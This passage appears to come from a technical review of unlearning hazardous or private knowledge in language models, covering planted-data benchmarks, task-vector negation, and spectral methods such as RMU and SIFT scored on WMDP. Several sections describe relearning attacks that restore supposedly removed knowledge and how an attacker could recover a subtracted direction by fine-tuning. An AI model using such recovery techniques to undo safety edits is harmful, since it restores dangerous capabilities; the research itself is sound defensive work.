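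To measure precision, the researchers give every weight a score, such as how much it changed during unlearning or how far it moved back toward its value before the data was planted. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside it, also known as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For example, if two weights inside the mask changed by 5 and 3, and three outside changed by 4, 2 and 1, the inside weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not distinguish weights inside the mask from those outside it. The researchers tried several kinds of score and reported the highest precision for each method.

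The three existing methods tested were SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit. SimNPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. MemFlex uses gradients to select modules where the forget and retain data differ, and changes only those. AlphaEdit rewrites facts in a few MLP matrices, and restricts the changes to directions that should leave preserved knowledge unaffected. For comparison, OracleGrad was given the forget mask. Within the mask, it raises the loss on the data to be forgotten and lowers it on the data to be kept.

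The table shows the results of unlearning email addresses. In every test, the retain set held a different kind of data from the forget set, because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets held the same kind. Recall is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Method | Recall, forget set | Recall, retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
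| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

Across all four kinds of data and both models, the existing methods had precision between 0.500 and 0.516, and OracleGrad had precision between 0.910 and 0.915. Its precision is high by construction, since it can't change anything outside the mask. The more informative result is that such a simple method made the models forget almost everything they were supposed to and keep the rest.

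On the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad's recall scores with a precision of exactly 0.500, so good recall scores do not show that an edit changed the right weights. MemFlex also did hidden damage. The correct tokens for the retained data still ranked first, but the probability of a whole answer fell to almost zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad. SimNPO did obvious damage, lowering the model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points depending on the data removed.

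Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten data. They fine-tuned each edited model to answer questions about other synthetic people, whose data it had memorized but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked about each of 100 forgotten people up to 200 times and counted the people whose data leaked at least once. For email addresses, models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. Those edited with SimNPO leaked less, and those edited with OracleGrad leaked least. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. The 7B model edited with MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, an exception the researchers don't explain.

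### What a planted location can show

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise edits are more likely to erase knowledge than to hide it. OracleGrad's results support this, but the comparison between methods is weaker evidence. The existing methods leaked very different amounts despite having nearly the same precision, so something else must explain those differences. AlphaEdit had also left much of the data in place before the attack.

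Boglioni and colleagues did not run a control in which OracleGrad used the wrong mask, such as a different random 15% of the weights, the combined size of the three forget masks. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the wrong region worked as well as the right one, judged by the model's answers. If the wrong mask also did well in LACUNA but the data then came back, location would matter for complete removal even when it doesn't affect the answers. If the data stayed gone, OracleGrad's success would be due more to its training objective, or to changing only a small part of the network, than to the mask's location.

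Low precision also comes partly from how the masks were made. Every large weight matrix contains about the same share of planted weights, so a method that selects whole modules, like MemFlex, can't improve its precision by choosing better ones. Gradients don't reveal the mask either, because for one token the gradient of the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ, which depends on the activity in that row and column, not on whether that weight learned the data. A method could therefore score 0.5 here and still be good at finding knowledge that training had concentrated in certain layers or neurons.

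The mask results are weak evidence about where ordinary training puts knowledge. In preliminary tests, the models memorized about as well with masks made of whole attention heads and neurons as with scattered weights. This fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that a network can store a fact in many places. Storing data at a chosen location is therefore no evidence that the network would have used a compact location by itself. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized, and suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training instead.

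LACUNA's data, like random labels, is easier to separate than hazardous knowledge, which overlaps with ordinary science. One person's phone number is unrelated to another's, and the forget and retain groups never shared a mask.

Nobody seems to have scored a method that decomposes the weights, such as the curvature edit, on LACUNA. The closest method scored is AlphaEdit, which looks for directions in the activations that preserved knowledge barely uses. It worked poorly because questions about people to forget and people to retain had the same format and produced activations in overlapping directions. Making it forget more lowered recall of both groups almost equally. The curvature edit would probably also suppress recall of both groups together, since their data is equally rare.

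LACUNA's precision score would also be a poor measure of a spectral edit. In a two-by-two matrix, for example, the planted weights might be the top left and bottom right. A rank-one change alters the weight in row i and column j by uᵢvⱼ. If it alters both planted weights, u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ are all nonzero, so it must also alter the other two weights. A sum of many rank-one changes could match a scattered mask, but there is no reason to expect a match when those changes are chosen from averages over data. A fairer test would plant the personal data along chosen directions of each matrix. CrispEdit already restricts training to low-curvature directions, so the same technique could put one group's data in low-curvature directions and another's in high-curvature ones. Researchers could then check whether a spectral edit removes only the intended group's data, and whether that data returns after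 further training.

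## Task vectors: subtracting what fine-tuning added

Instead of searching a finished model for the weights that store some knowledge, an editor can train the model further on that knowledge and record how the weights change. This record is the task vector,

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base,

where θ_base lists all the weights before fine-tuning and θ_tuned lists them afterwards. Removal by negation moves the base model in the opposite direction:

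θ_edited = θ_base − ατ,

where α sets the strength of the edit. If moving along τ makes the model better at a task, moving backwards along it should make the model worse at that task, and ideally at nothing else.

Subtraction is exact when the unwanted knowledge came from fine-tuning. If a developer fine-tuned a model on virology papers, subtracting τ from the tuned model restores the base model. But if the base model learned virology during pretraining, subtracting τ from it moves the weights past their starting point, to values that no training run has produced, so only experiments can show how the resulting model behaves.

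### When subtraction does damage

A hypothetical model has two perpendicular directions in its weights, one shared and one private. Its loss on ordinary text has a curvature of 100 along the shared direction and doesn't depend on the private direction at all. If the base model is at a minimum of this loss, moving a distance d along the shared direction raises the loss by ½·100·d². Moving back by 1 along either direction is assumed to lower the model's score on hazardous text by 1.

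| Task vector (shared, private) | α | Fall in hazardous score | Rise in ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 12.5 |

The vector (0.1, 1) is at 84 degrees to the shared direction, almost perpendicular, but subtracting it still does harm because the model's performance on ordinary text is very sensitive to changes along the shared direction. Doubling α doubles the removal but quadruples the damage.

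### Toxic text and image tasks

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. In one experiment, fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the toxic comments, eliminated toxic output but pushed perplexity above 10 billion, which made the model useless.

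They also edited CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. The eight target tasks included recognizing car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and ImageNet served as the control. The table shows average results for the largest version of CLIP they tested.

| | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 64.8% | 75.5% |
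| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector added | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same size as the task vector in each layer. Both edits lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but the task vector lowered target accuracy by 46 points and the random one by only 4, so the direction of the edit matters. Some ability remained, however. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, found that networks of this design with random weights score about 5% on the same tasks.

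ImageNet is also an easy control because it has little in common with most of the targets. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors were usually nearly perpendicular, but overlapped more when the tasks were related. Adding the vector for handwritten digits could improve accuracy on photographed house numbers, so subtracting it would probably reduce it. For a virology vector, immunology would be a stricter control than the MMLU average.

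*Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists toxicity, untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination among the safety problems that researchers have treated with negation. Unlike hazardous knowledge, these are mostly tendencies in what a model produces. A model that has stopped producing insults may still contain the knowledge of which words are insulting, but a biosecurity team needs to remove the hazardous knowledge itself.

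### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues asked why negation spares other tasks at all. Their answer is a property they call weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the sets of inputs for each task, with no overlap between them. A model f with base weights θ₀ is weight disentangled if

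f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σₜ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ),

where gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of these sets. On a satellite photograph, for example, only the satellite task's vector can make a difference.

To test this for two tasks, they compared the model's answers with one task vector added and with both added:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁(answers differ) + P₂(answers differ).

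P₁ is the share of task 1's images on which adding α₂τ₂ changes the answer of a model that already has α₁τ₁. P₂ is the same share for task 2's images, with the two vectors swapped. If adding α₂τ₂ changes 3% of the answers on task 1 and adding α₁τ₁ changes 5% of those on task 2, ξ is 0.08. In CLIP, the error was small close to the base weights and grew when both α₁ and α₂ exceeded 1, so disentanglement holds only for fairly small edits. Methods that take many steps and recompute the direction as they go, including some tested on WMDP, can partly avoid this limit.

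An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output depends on them almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues rejected this for CLIP because a linear approximation of the fine-tuned models was much less accurate than the models themselves. But linear models were more disentangled. When they fine-tuned a linear approximation of CLIP from the start, negation lowered the largest model's average target accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy was 72.5% in both cases.

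Pretraining seems to create the separation. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller network from random weights on each of the eight tasks, and its accuracy averaged 48.5%. Adding all eight task vectors to the random weights gave 5.5%, about the same as guessing. Adding the task vectors in the pretrained model gave 71.4%. The researchers also examined the matrix H from the theory of wide networks, which measures how much correcting the output on one example changes the output on another. The patterns that pretrained CLIP used to learn satellite photographs were concentrated on those photographs and much weaker on pictures of cars.

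This is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove one ability and keep the rest, but the definition assumes that the tasks have separate inputs, as satellite photographs and pictures of cars are. It doesn't cover inputs that belong to both tasks, such as a question about how a virus enters a cell, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The definition also concerns only where an edit has effects, so a perfectly disentangled edit would be selective but could still leave the target knowledge in the weights.

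Developers can encourage disentanglement while making the task vector. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) does this by adding a penalty during linearized fine-tuning. The penalty uses K-FAC to summarize the curvature of the other tasks. In the two-direction example, such a penalty would push the task vector from (0.1, 1) toward (0, 1).

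### The singular directions of an update

A separation might also appear in the spectrum of a task vector. *Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) splits each task vector into one matrix Δ per layer and applies the SVD to each matrix. The resulting singular values describe the change from fine-tuning, not the model's weights.

Fine-tuning changed the weights mainly along a few directions. Keeping only the strongest 3% of singular components in each layer reduced average accuracy over 20 image tasks by about 1.5%, from 91.4%. If these directions were specific to the task, an editor could subtract them safely.

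To measure how much different tasks overlap, Gargiulo and colleagues place the tasks' left singular vectors side by side in a matrix U, their right singular vectors in V, and their singular values in Σ. Their interference score is

‖(UᵀU − I)Σ(VᵀV − I)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It is zero if the tasks share no directions. A simple case shows why this can be more informative than the angle between two task vectors. Take

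Δ₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and Δ₂ = u₁v₂ᵀ + u₂v₁ᵀ.

These updates are exactly perpendicular when treated as lists of numbers, but they respond to the same two input directions and write to the same two output directions. Their interference score is 4, the same as for two identical updates. Subtracting Δ₁ would change the model's response to every input that Δ₂ acts on. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that real task vectors can also have a small overall cosine similarity while their strongest singular directions overlap substantially. The near-perpendicular vectors that Ilharco and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of separation than they appear.

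Gargiulo and colleagues found the most interference in the early layers, which they attribute to features that many tasks share. When they combined eight tasks in one model, adding the ordinary task vectors preserved 76.5% of the accuracy of separate fine-tuned models. Truncating each update to its strongest directions first gave 75.2%. Making different tasks' singular vectors perpendicular gave 82.6% alone and 92.3% with truncation. Truncation alone didn't separate the tasks because their strongest directions overlapped. *AdaRank* (2025) explains that decomposing each task's update separately doesn't remove correlations between tasks.

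These experiments added task vectors instead of subtracting them, but they suggest that truncating a virology vector before subtracting it would keep much of what it shares with the rest of biology.

### Ethos: filtering a task vector

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, tried to filter out the shared part using the singular directions of the model's own weights. For toxicity, the method has five steps:

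1. Fine-tune the base model on harmless comments, and call the change in weights Δ_aux.
2. Apply the SVD to each weight matrix of this new model, giving directions U and V.
3. Fine-tune the original base model on toxic comments, and call the change Δ_task.
4. Compute S = UᵀΔ_taskV. Set to zero every entry smaller than 3% of the largest one, and rebuild the filtered change from what remains.
5. Add Δ_aux to the base weights and subtract α times the filtered change.

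The filter is based on the assumption that fine-tuning makes small changes in directions that hold general knowledge, since the model already has that knowledge, and large changes in those that hold the undesired material. It ranks directions by how much they changed, not by how strong they were in the base model, so Ethos doesn't test whether undesired knowledge sits at the weak end of the original spectrum. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) cites earlier work that places noisy or rarely used information there. Recording where the surviving entries of S fall in the original ordering could show whether undesired knowledge is there too.

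The results for OPT-1.3B, an open language model, let us judge the auxiliary vector and the filter separately. All the edits used α = 0.6.

| | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.5% | 12.52 |
| Plain negation | 1.0% | 16.65 |
| Filter only | 1.5% | 16.60 |
| Auxiliary vector only | 1.0% | 12.68 |
| Ethos (both) | 0.0% | 12.59 |

Ethos avoided nearly all the damage of plain negation, but the auxiliary vector alone accounts for 98% of that improvement. The two-direction example shows how this vector can help. If toxic comments give the task vector (0.1, 1) and harmless comments in the same style give the auxiliary vector (0.1, 0), adding the auxiliary vector and subtracting the toxic one leaves (0, −1), which doesn't move the weights along the shared direction. This requires harmless text that closely matches the toxic text, but it doesn't require a spectrum. The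 comparison is also somewhat unfair to plain negation, whose perplexity rose sharply once α exceeded 0.5.

On Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, adding the filter to the auxiliary vector reduced toxic responses from 6% to 5%, a difference of two responses in 200. In social bias tests on GPT-2, the filter improved the overall scores for gender and religion but worsened the score for race. The filter's separate contribution is small, though Gao and colleagues argue that it needs the auxiliary vector to line up the directions.

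The filter's assumption is also doubtful for hazardous knowledge. If general knowledge changes little during fine-tuning because the model already has it, the same should be true of any virology the model learned in pretraining. The filter would then discard some of the knowledge that subtraction was supposed to remove.

### Memorized text and the cost of forgetting

Gao and colleagues also tested text that models had memorized during pretraining. They fine-tuned two GPT-Neo models on passages from the models' own training data, subtracted the task vectors, and checked whether the models could still reproduce 50 tokens of each passage exactly after seeing the preceding 50. The table shows the results of plain negation.

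| | 125M: recited | 125M: perplexity | 1.3B: recited | 1.3B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.8% | 21.9 | 44.7% | 11.3 |
| α = 0.5 | 7.0% | 22.7 | 19.8% | 11.4 |
| α = 1 | 1.0% | 25.6 | 3.8% | 11.8 |

GPT-2 models of similar sizes, which had not trained on this dataset, recited 0.4% and 1.9%. Negation can therefore suppress material from pretraining, though it raised perplexity by about 5% for the larger model and 17% for the smaller one. Ethos did no better than plain negation here. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because they used no auxiliary vector.

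Exact recitation is easy to disrupt, though, and a drop in per-token accuracy from about 98% to 94% could explain the larger model's result. Partial matches also fell, which suggests that the edit did more than introduce an occasional wrong word. But the researchers already had the passages they wanted to remove and tested on those same passages, so the result doesn't show whether negation also removes memorized text they hadn't identified.

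As α increases, each further reduction in target accuracy does more damage to other tasks. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) varied α for image models, mostly using task vectors from a different model. At α = 0.5, negation lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. At α = 1, the losses were 35.2, 4.6 and 6.7 points. Doubling the edit therefore roughly quadrupled the damage to the other tasks, as in the two-direction example, but increased the reduction on the target by only about 50%. Raising α from 2 to 4 lowered target accuracy by another 8 points and cut ImageNet accuracy from 47.0% to 21.6%.

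Recent methods try to reduce this side effect by changing the vector. *Unmerge* (2026) compares ways of making image classifiers forget groups of classes, such as trees. Its own method came closer to matching a model retrained without those classes than plain negation or a version that merges several task vectors. The paper attributes the difference to overlap between a vector trained on the forget set and directions used for the retained classes.

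*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the single α with a separate scale for each weight. It reports better forgetting and retention than other methods on the harder versions of TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. The model learned those facts through fine-tuning, which makes them a favorable case for subtraction. Knowledge from pretraining has no single before-and-after difference to subtract. Virology, for example, appears in many documents throughout training, mixed with other subjects, and each update depends on what the model has already learned.

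### A small update can control a lot of knowledge

A task vector contains only the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. Its concentration in few singular directions therefore doesn't show that the model stores the task's knowledge in few directions. If the weights already encoded that knowledge before fine-tuning, a small change may be enough to make the model use it more readily.

Suppose a matrix W stores 1,000 facts about viruses in 1,000 separate directions. The network multiplies W's output by a gate, a single number it computes from the prompt using one list of weights. For virology prompts, the gate is 1 in the base model. Fine-tuning on virology text raises it to 2 by changing only that list, so the update has rank one. Subtracting the task vector with α = 1 lowers the gate from 1 to 0. The model then answers no virology questions, which would look like complete forgetting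 on a benchmark, but all 1,000 facts are still in W. Retraining on a handful of them could raise the gate again and restore access to the rest.

Real fine-tuning probably falls between this extreme and writing every fact afresh. Gao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes low-rank changes to a model's matrices, amplifies particular directions. They take these directions to reflect the information in the new data, but we would also expect amplification if the model already held that information. Ethos uses LoRA, so its updates have low rank by design. The updates that Gargiulo and colleagues studied are better evidence that fine-tuning changes few directions, but we can still infer little from them about how many directions the underlying knowledge occupies.

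Subtraction also preserves information that truncation would destroy, so anyone who has τ can add it back and recover the original weights exactly. An attacker without τ could look for a similar direction by fine-tuning the edited model on related text, and this might not take long. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors settled quickly into their final direction, and that in two image tasks a few hundred training steps gave nearly the full benefit. They started from unedited models, so the speed of recovery after negation would have to be tested separately. Making the task vector is also risky, because it involves training a copy of the model that is better at the hazardous subject.

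Researchers could use the *Hubble* models to test directly how much a task vector reveals about where knowledge is stored, since some of the models saw a set of planted biographies during pretraining and others did not. They could fine-tune both kinds on those biographies and compare the rank of the updates. If the model that already knew the biographies needed a much lower-rank update, its task vector would mostly reflect easier access to knowledge stored elsewhere. They could then subtract that vector and use Deeb and Roger's relearning test to check for knowledge left in the weights.

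## Removing hazardous knowledge with spectral methods, and whether it returns

Subtracting a task vector takes one step, but most attempts to remove hazardous knowledge train the model for many steps and recompute the direction each time. The developer supplies a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text, and trains the model to minimize

L_forget + α·L_retain.

L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the hazardous text, L_retain falls as its behavior on ordinary text gets closer to the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two. The forget set usually comes from documents released with WMDP, and the retain set is often a collection of Wikipedia articles. The developer hopes WMDP accuracy will fall toward 25%, the score expected from random guessing, while MMLU accuracy stays the same.

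In 2026, several groups added a spectral decomposition to this design. They decompose the gradients or activations that the forget and retain text produce, rather than ranking the pieces of the model's own weights. The forget set therefore determines what to remove, and the spectrum only shapes the edit. Good results would show that a spectrum can make a targeted edit cleaner, but not that hazardous knowledge sits at one end of the weight spectrum.

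### RMU, the usual baseline

Most of these methods build on RMU, the activation-scrambling method of Li and colleagues, or compare themselves with it. RMU works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Pick one layer, a random direction u in its activations, and a length c. These stay fixed.
3. Run hazardous text through the model being edited, and measure the squared distance between the layer's activation and c·u.
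4. Run ordinary text through both models, and measure the squared distance between their activations at that layer.
5. Change the weights to reduce the first distance plus α times the second, and repeat.

If h(x) is the edited model's activation and h₀(x) the frozen copy's, the quantity to minimize is

E_forget‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α·E_retain‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

On hazardous text, the later layers then receive roughly the same meaningless vector for every question, so the model can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. *Subspace Control* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original RMU implementation for Zephyr-7B changes weights only in layers 5, 6 and 7. The later layers keep whatever they stored, and any training that restores normal activations at layer 7 could bring it back into use. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining recovered most of what RMU had appeared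 to remove.

### SIFT and the conflict between forgetting and retaining

The forget and retain objectives often pull the weights in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients while RMU edited Zephyr-7B, and found it was clearly negative at some training steps and layers, especially around layer 7. BLUR, an existing method, deletes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. But when Huang and colleagues trained the model on the deleted part alone, its performance on ordinary text improved, so BLUR discards something useful.

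Their own method, SIFT, keeps both. It decomposes two momentum matrices, which are running averages of recent gradients, one for the forget objective and one for the retain objective. When the two objectives conflict strongly (a cosine similarity below −0.1), SIFT does the following:

1. Apply the SVD to each momentum matrix and keep its K strongest singular directions.
2. Put the two sets of directions side by side, and replace them with the closest set in which all directions are perpendicular.
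3. Change the weights along all these directions with equal strength.

For example, suppose K is 1 and the two output directions are 60 degrees apart. Turning each direction outward by 15 degrees gives the closest perpendicular pair, so each objective keeps most of its original direction. At other steps and layers, SIFT uses the optimizer Muon, which computes the SVD of the overall momentum, UΣVᵀ, and updates the weights along UVᵀ. This gives every singular direction the same strength.

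All methods in the table use the RMU objective on Zephyr-7B. POME applies a truncated SVD once, to a finished task vector. The "open answers" column measures how closely the facts in the model's free-form biology answers match those in the original model's answers, so lower scores are meant to indicate more forgetting.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Open answers, biology | MMLU |
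|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.1% | 44.8% | 62.3% | 58.2% |
| Plain RMU | 31.7% | 29.4% | 14.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU with Muon | 31.3% | 28.6% | 14.2% | 56.4% |
| POME | 29.2% | 27.5% | 15.8% | 57.3% |
| BLUR | 28.6% | 27.3% | 9.3% | 57.1% |
| SIFT | 26.8% | 26.4% | 5.4% | 56.8% |

SIFT brought both WMDP scores close to chance, but it lowered MMLU slightly and took about twice as long to run as plain RMU. Plain RMU alone lowered the biology score by 32.4 points, compared with 37.3 for SIFT. POME came within 2.4 points of SIFT on biology and kept a slightly higher MMLU score, so repeated spectral corrections during training added little on the multiple-choice tests.

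The difference on open answers is larger, and Huang and colleagues take it as evidence that SIFT removes the knowledge itself. However, if a model wrote nonsense about viruses, its answers would also differ from the original model's. Huang and colleagues report no relearning test, which would better distinguish removal from disruption.

SIFT worked best with K = 128. With K = 64, it preserved general ability but removed less hazardous knowledge, and above 256 it did worse at both. The momentum matrices have more than 4,000 dimensions, but about 120 directions accounted for 99% of the sum of their squared singular values. This number describes the update, not how many directions hazardous knowledge occupies, and RMU itself may explain why it is so low. At the target layer, the gradient of the forget term for one token is 2(h − c·u). If c·u is much longer than h, this is close to −2c·u for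 every token, so the sum of the g·aᵀ terms is close to a rank-one matrix, whatever the forget set is about.

### Whether to keep the weak directions

Two other methods decompose the gradient of the combined forget and retain objective, and they treat its weak singular directions in opposite ways.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, strengthen the gradient's weaker directions. Like Muon, their method replaces the gradient UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ. They justify this on the grounds that an update's largest singular value limits how much it can change the layer's output for an input of a given size. Suppose the gradient has singular values 3 and 1, and the update's singular values may not exceed 1. Scaling the whole gradient down to fit gives strengths of 1 and ⅓, which lower the loss at an initial rate of 3 × 1 + 1 × ⅓, or about 3.33. Giving both directions a strength of 1 raises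 that rate to 4. Computing the SVD at every step is too slow for a large model, so the researchers use optimizers that approximate this update. Of these, SOAP worked best.

In *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) delete the weak directions because, they argue, a small singular value often means that the forget and retain gradients have nearly canceled out. If the forget gradient is 3 along some direction and the retain gradient is −2.9, the combined gradient is only 0.1. Moving in that direction helps forgetting slightly but damages retained knowledge almost as much.

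They make this precise with a bound. Let G_f and G_r be the forget and retain gradients, v a singular direction of their sum, and σ its singular value. If σ ≤ ρ(‖G_f v‖ + ‖G_r v‖) for some ρ below 1/√2, then the cosine similarity between G_f v and G_r v is at most 2ρ² − 1. For example, if ρ = 1/2, the cosine is at most −0.5.

The bound shows that a small singular value implies conflict between the two gradients, unless both are weak in that direction, but a large one doesn't rule conflict out. For example, a forget gradient of 10 and a retain gradient of −4 conflict completely, but their sum has a strength of 6 and wouldn't be removed. Bai and colleagues exclude such cases with an extra assumption about how much gradient strengths vary. They acknowledge that measuring the conflict directly might work better, though it would take more computation.

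The table shows how each method would treat a gradient with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. (SIFT decomposes the forget and retain momentum separately, so its row applies to each of them.)

| Method | Strengths in the update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 10, 1, 0.1 |
| Spectral Unlearning | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral Saliency, keeping two directions | 10, 1, 0 |
| SIFT with K = 2 | 1, 1, 0 |

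Both *Spectral Unlearning* and *Spectral Saliency* report improvements over ordinary updates, and neither seems to test the other's approach. SIFT's results suggest the two approaches may be partly compatible, since SIFT gives the strong directions equal strength and drops the weak ones.

Bai and colleagues tested their method on image models and on TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, but not on WMDP. On TOFU, it raised the average of the forgetting and utility scores from 0.820 to 0.854 when the model had to forget 1% of the data and from 0.841 to 0.852 at 10%, but lowered it from 0.839 to 0.834 at 5%. In an experiment with photographs, dropping the weakest 30% of the directions worked best, and dropping 90% was clearly worse.

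Choi and colleagues tested on WMDP, again with Zephyr-7B. They applied ordinary and spectral updates to three objectives: gradient difference, NPO and RMU. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. NPO makes the answers in the forget set less likely than they are under a frozen copy of the model, and its loss levels off so that training stays stable.

| Objective and update | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
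|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.9% | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Gradient difference, ordinary | 29.2% | 25.7% | 45.3% |
| Gradient difference, spectral | 27.9% | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| NPO, ordinary | 51.2% | 33.8% | 54.2% |
| NPO, spectral | 40.9% | 31.8% | 55.8% |
| RMU, ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 53.9% |
| RMU, spectral | 30.3% | 25.8% | 54.8% |

Spectral updates improved every score, but RMU, the strongest of the three methods, improved least. Its MMLU score rose by 0.9 points, while the plain RMU baselines in this study and in Huang and colleagues' differ by more than three points. Careful tuning of RMU therefore matters more here than the choice of update.

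The evidence for spectral updates is stronger on RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about famous people that also tests closely related facts the model should keep. On Llama 3 8B, RMU with ordinary updates cut the score on these related facts from 0.819 to 0.456, while RMU with spectral updates cut it to 0.588. Spectral updates also removed the targeted knowledge slightly better. MMLU fell by only two or three points in both cases.

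### Protecting legitimate dual-use knowledge

An alternative is to decide in advance which related knowledge to protect. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* does this using legitimate questions from the same field as the hazardous ones, such as how to verify a security patch. The method runs these questions through the model and averages aaᵀ over the activations a that enter a chosen weight matrix, which gives the K-FAC matrix A for those questions. It then keeps the strongest singular directions of A, enough to hold 95% of its total strength, as the columns of a matrix V.

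Any change ΔW to the weights must then take the form ΔW(I − VVᵀ). If an activation a lies within the protected directions, VVᵀa equals a, so the change has no effect on it. Training raises the loss on hazardous text, up to a limit.

In the late attention matrices that the method edits, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which the paper concludes leaves plenty of room for unlearning. But the number of free dimensions matters less than how much of the hazardous activations lies in them. If 90% of the squared length of a hazardous question's activation lies within the protected directions, the edit can act only on the remaining 10%. The edit can therefore remove less of a hazardous topic that closely resembles legitimate science.

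The table shows the results for four models after training with this constraint.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 48.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% | 42.1% | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 32.3% |

Three of the models kept almost all of their hazardous knowledge. Granite lost most of it, but its MMLU score fell by 20 points. Granite still answered 99.8% of the legitimate dual-use questions, but this figure counts every response that isn't a refusal, including wrong answers.

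On Qwen, the edit did sharply reduce answers to open-ended hazardous requests. It seems to have done this by increasing refusals in models that already refused some requests, which included every model but SmolLM3. SmolLM3 complied with almost every hazardous request before the edit and still did afterwards.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, instead filter the hazardous text's activations, removing directions shared with retained knowledge before computing the update. Suppose a hazardous passage has the activation a = (5, 1), where the first direction is shared with ordinary text and the second is specific to the passage. The usual update g·aᵀ changes the output by 26g for this passage and by 25g for an ordinary activation of (5, 0). Removing the shared direction leaves g·(0, 1), which changes the output by g for the passage and has no effect on the ordinary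 activation. Making this update 26 times larger would restore the full effect on the passage and still not change the output for the ordinary activation.

The paper on orthogonal boundary unlearning argues that this method and similar ones may not protect specialist knowledge close to the hazardous knowledge, because they constrain their updates with general text or examples of refusals. Its own results suggest that protecting such specialist knowledge more carefully can leave little to remove.

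### What a fall on WMDP means

All these comparisons treat a drop in WMDP accuracy as evidence of forgetting. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) question whether this holds for the cybersecurity portion of WMDP. SHRED, an unlearning method that needs no retain set, lowers the probability of the correct token at the positions in the forget text that are hardest for the model to predict, which tend to hold names, dates and technical terms. It preserves the model's predictions elsewhere. It did well on four other benchmarks but lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy by only about three to five points without serious damage to MMLU.

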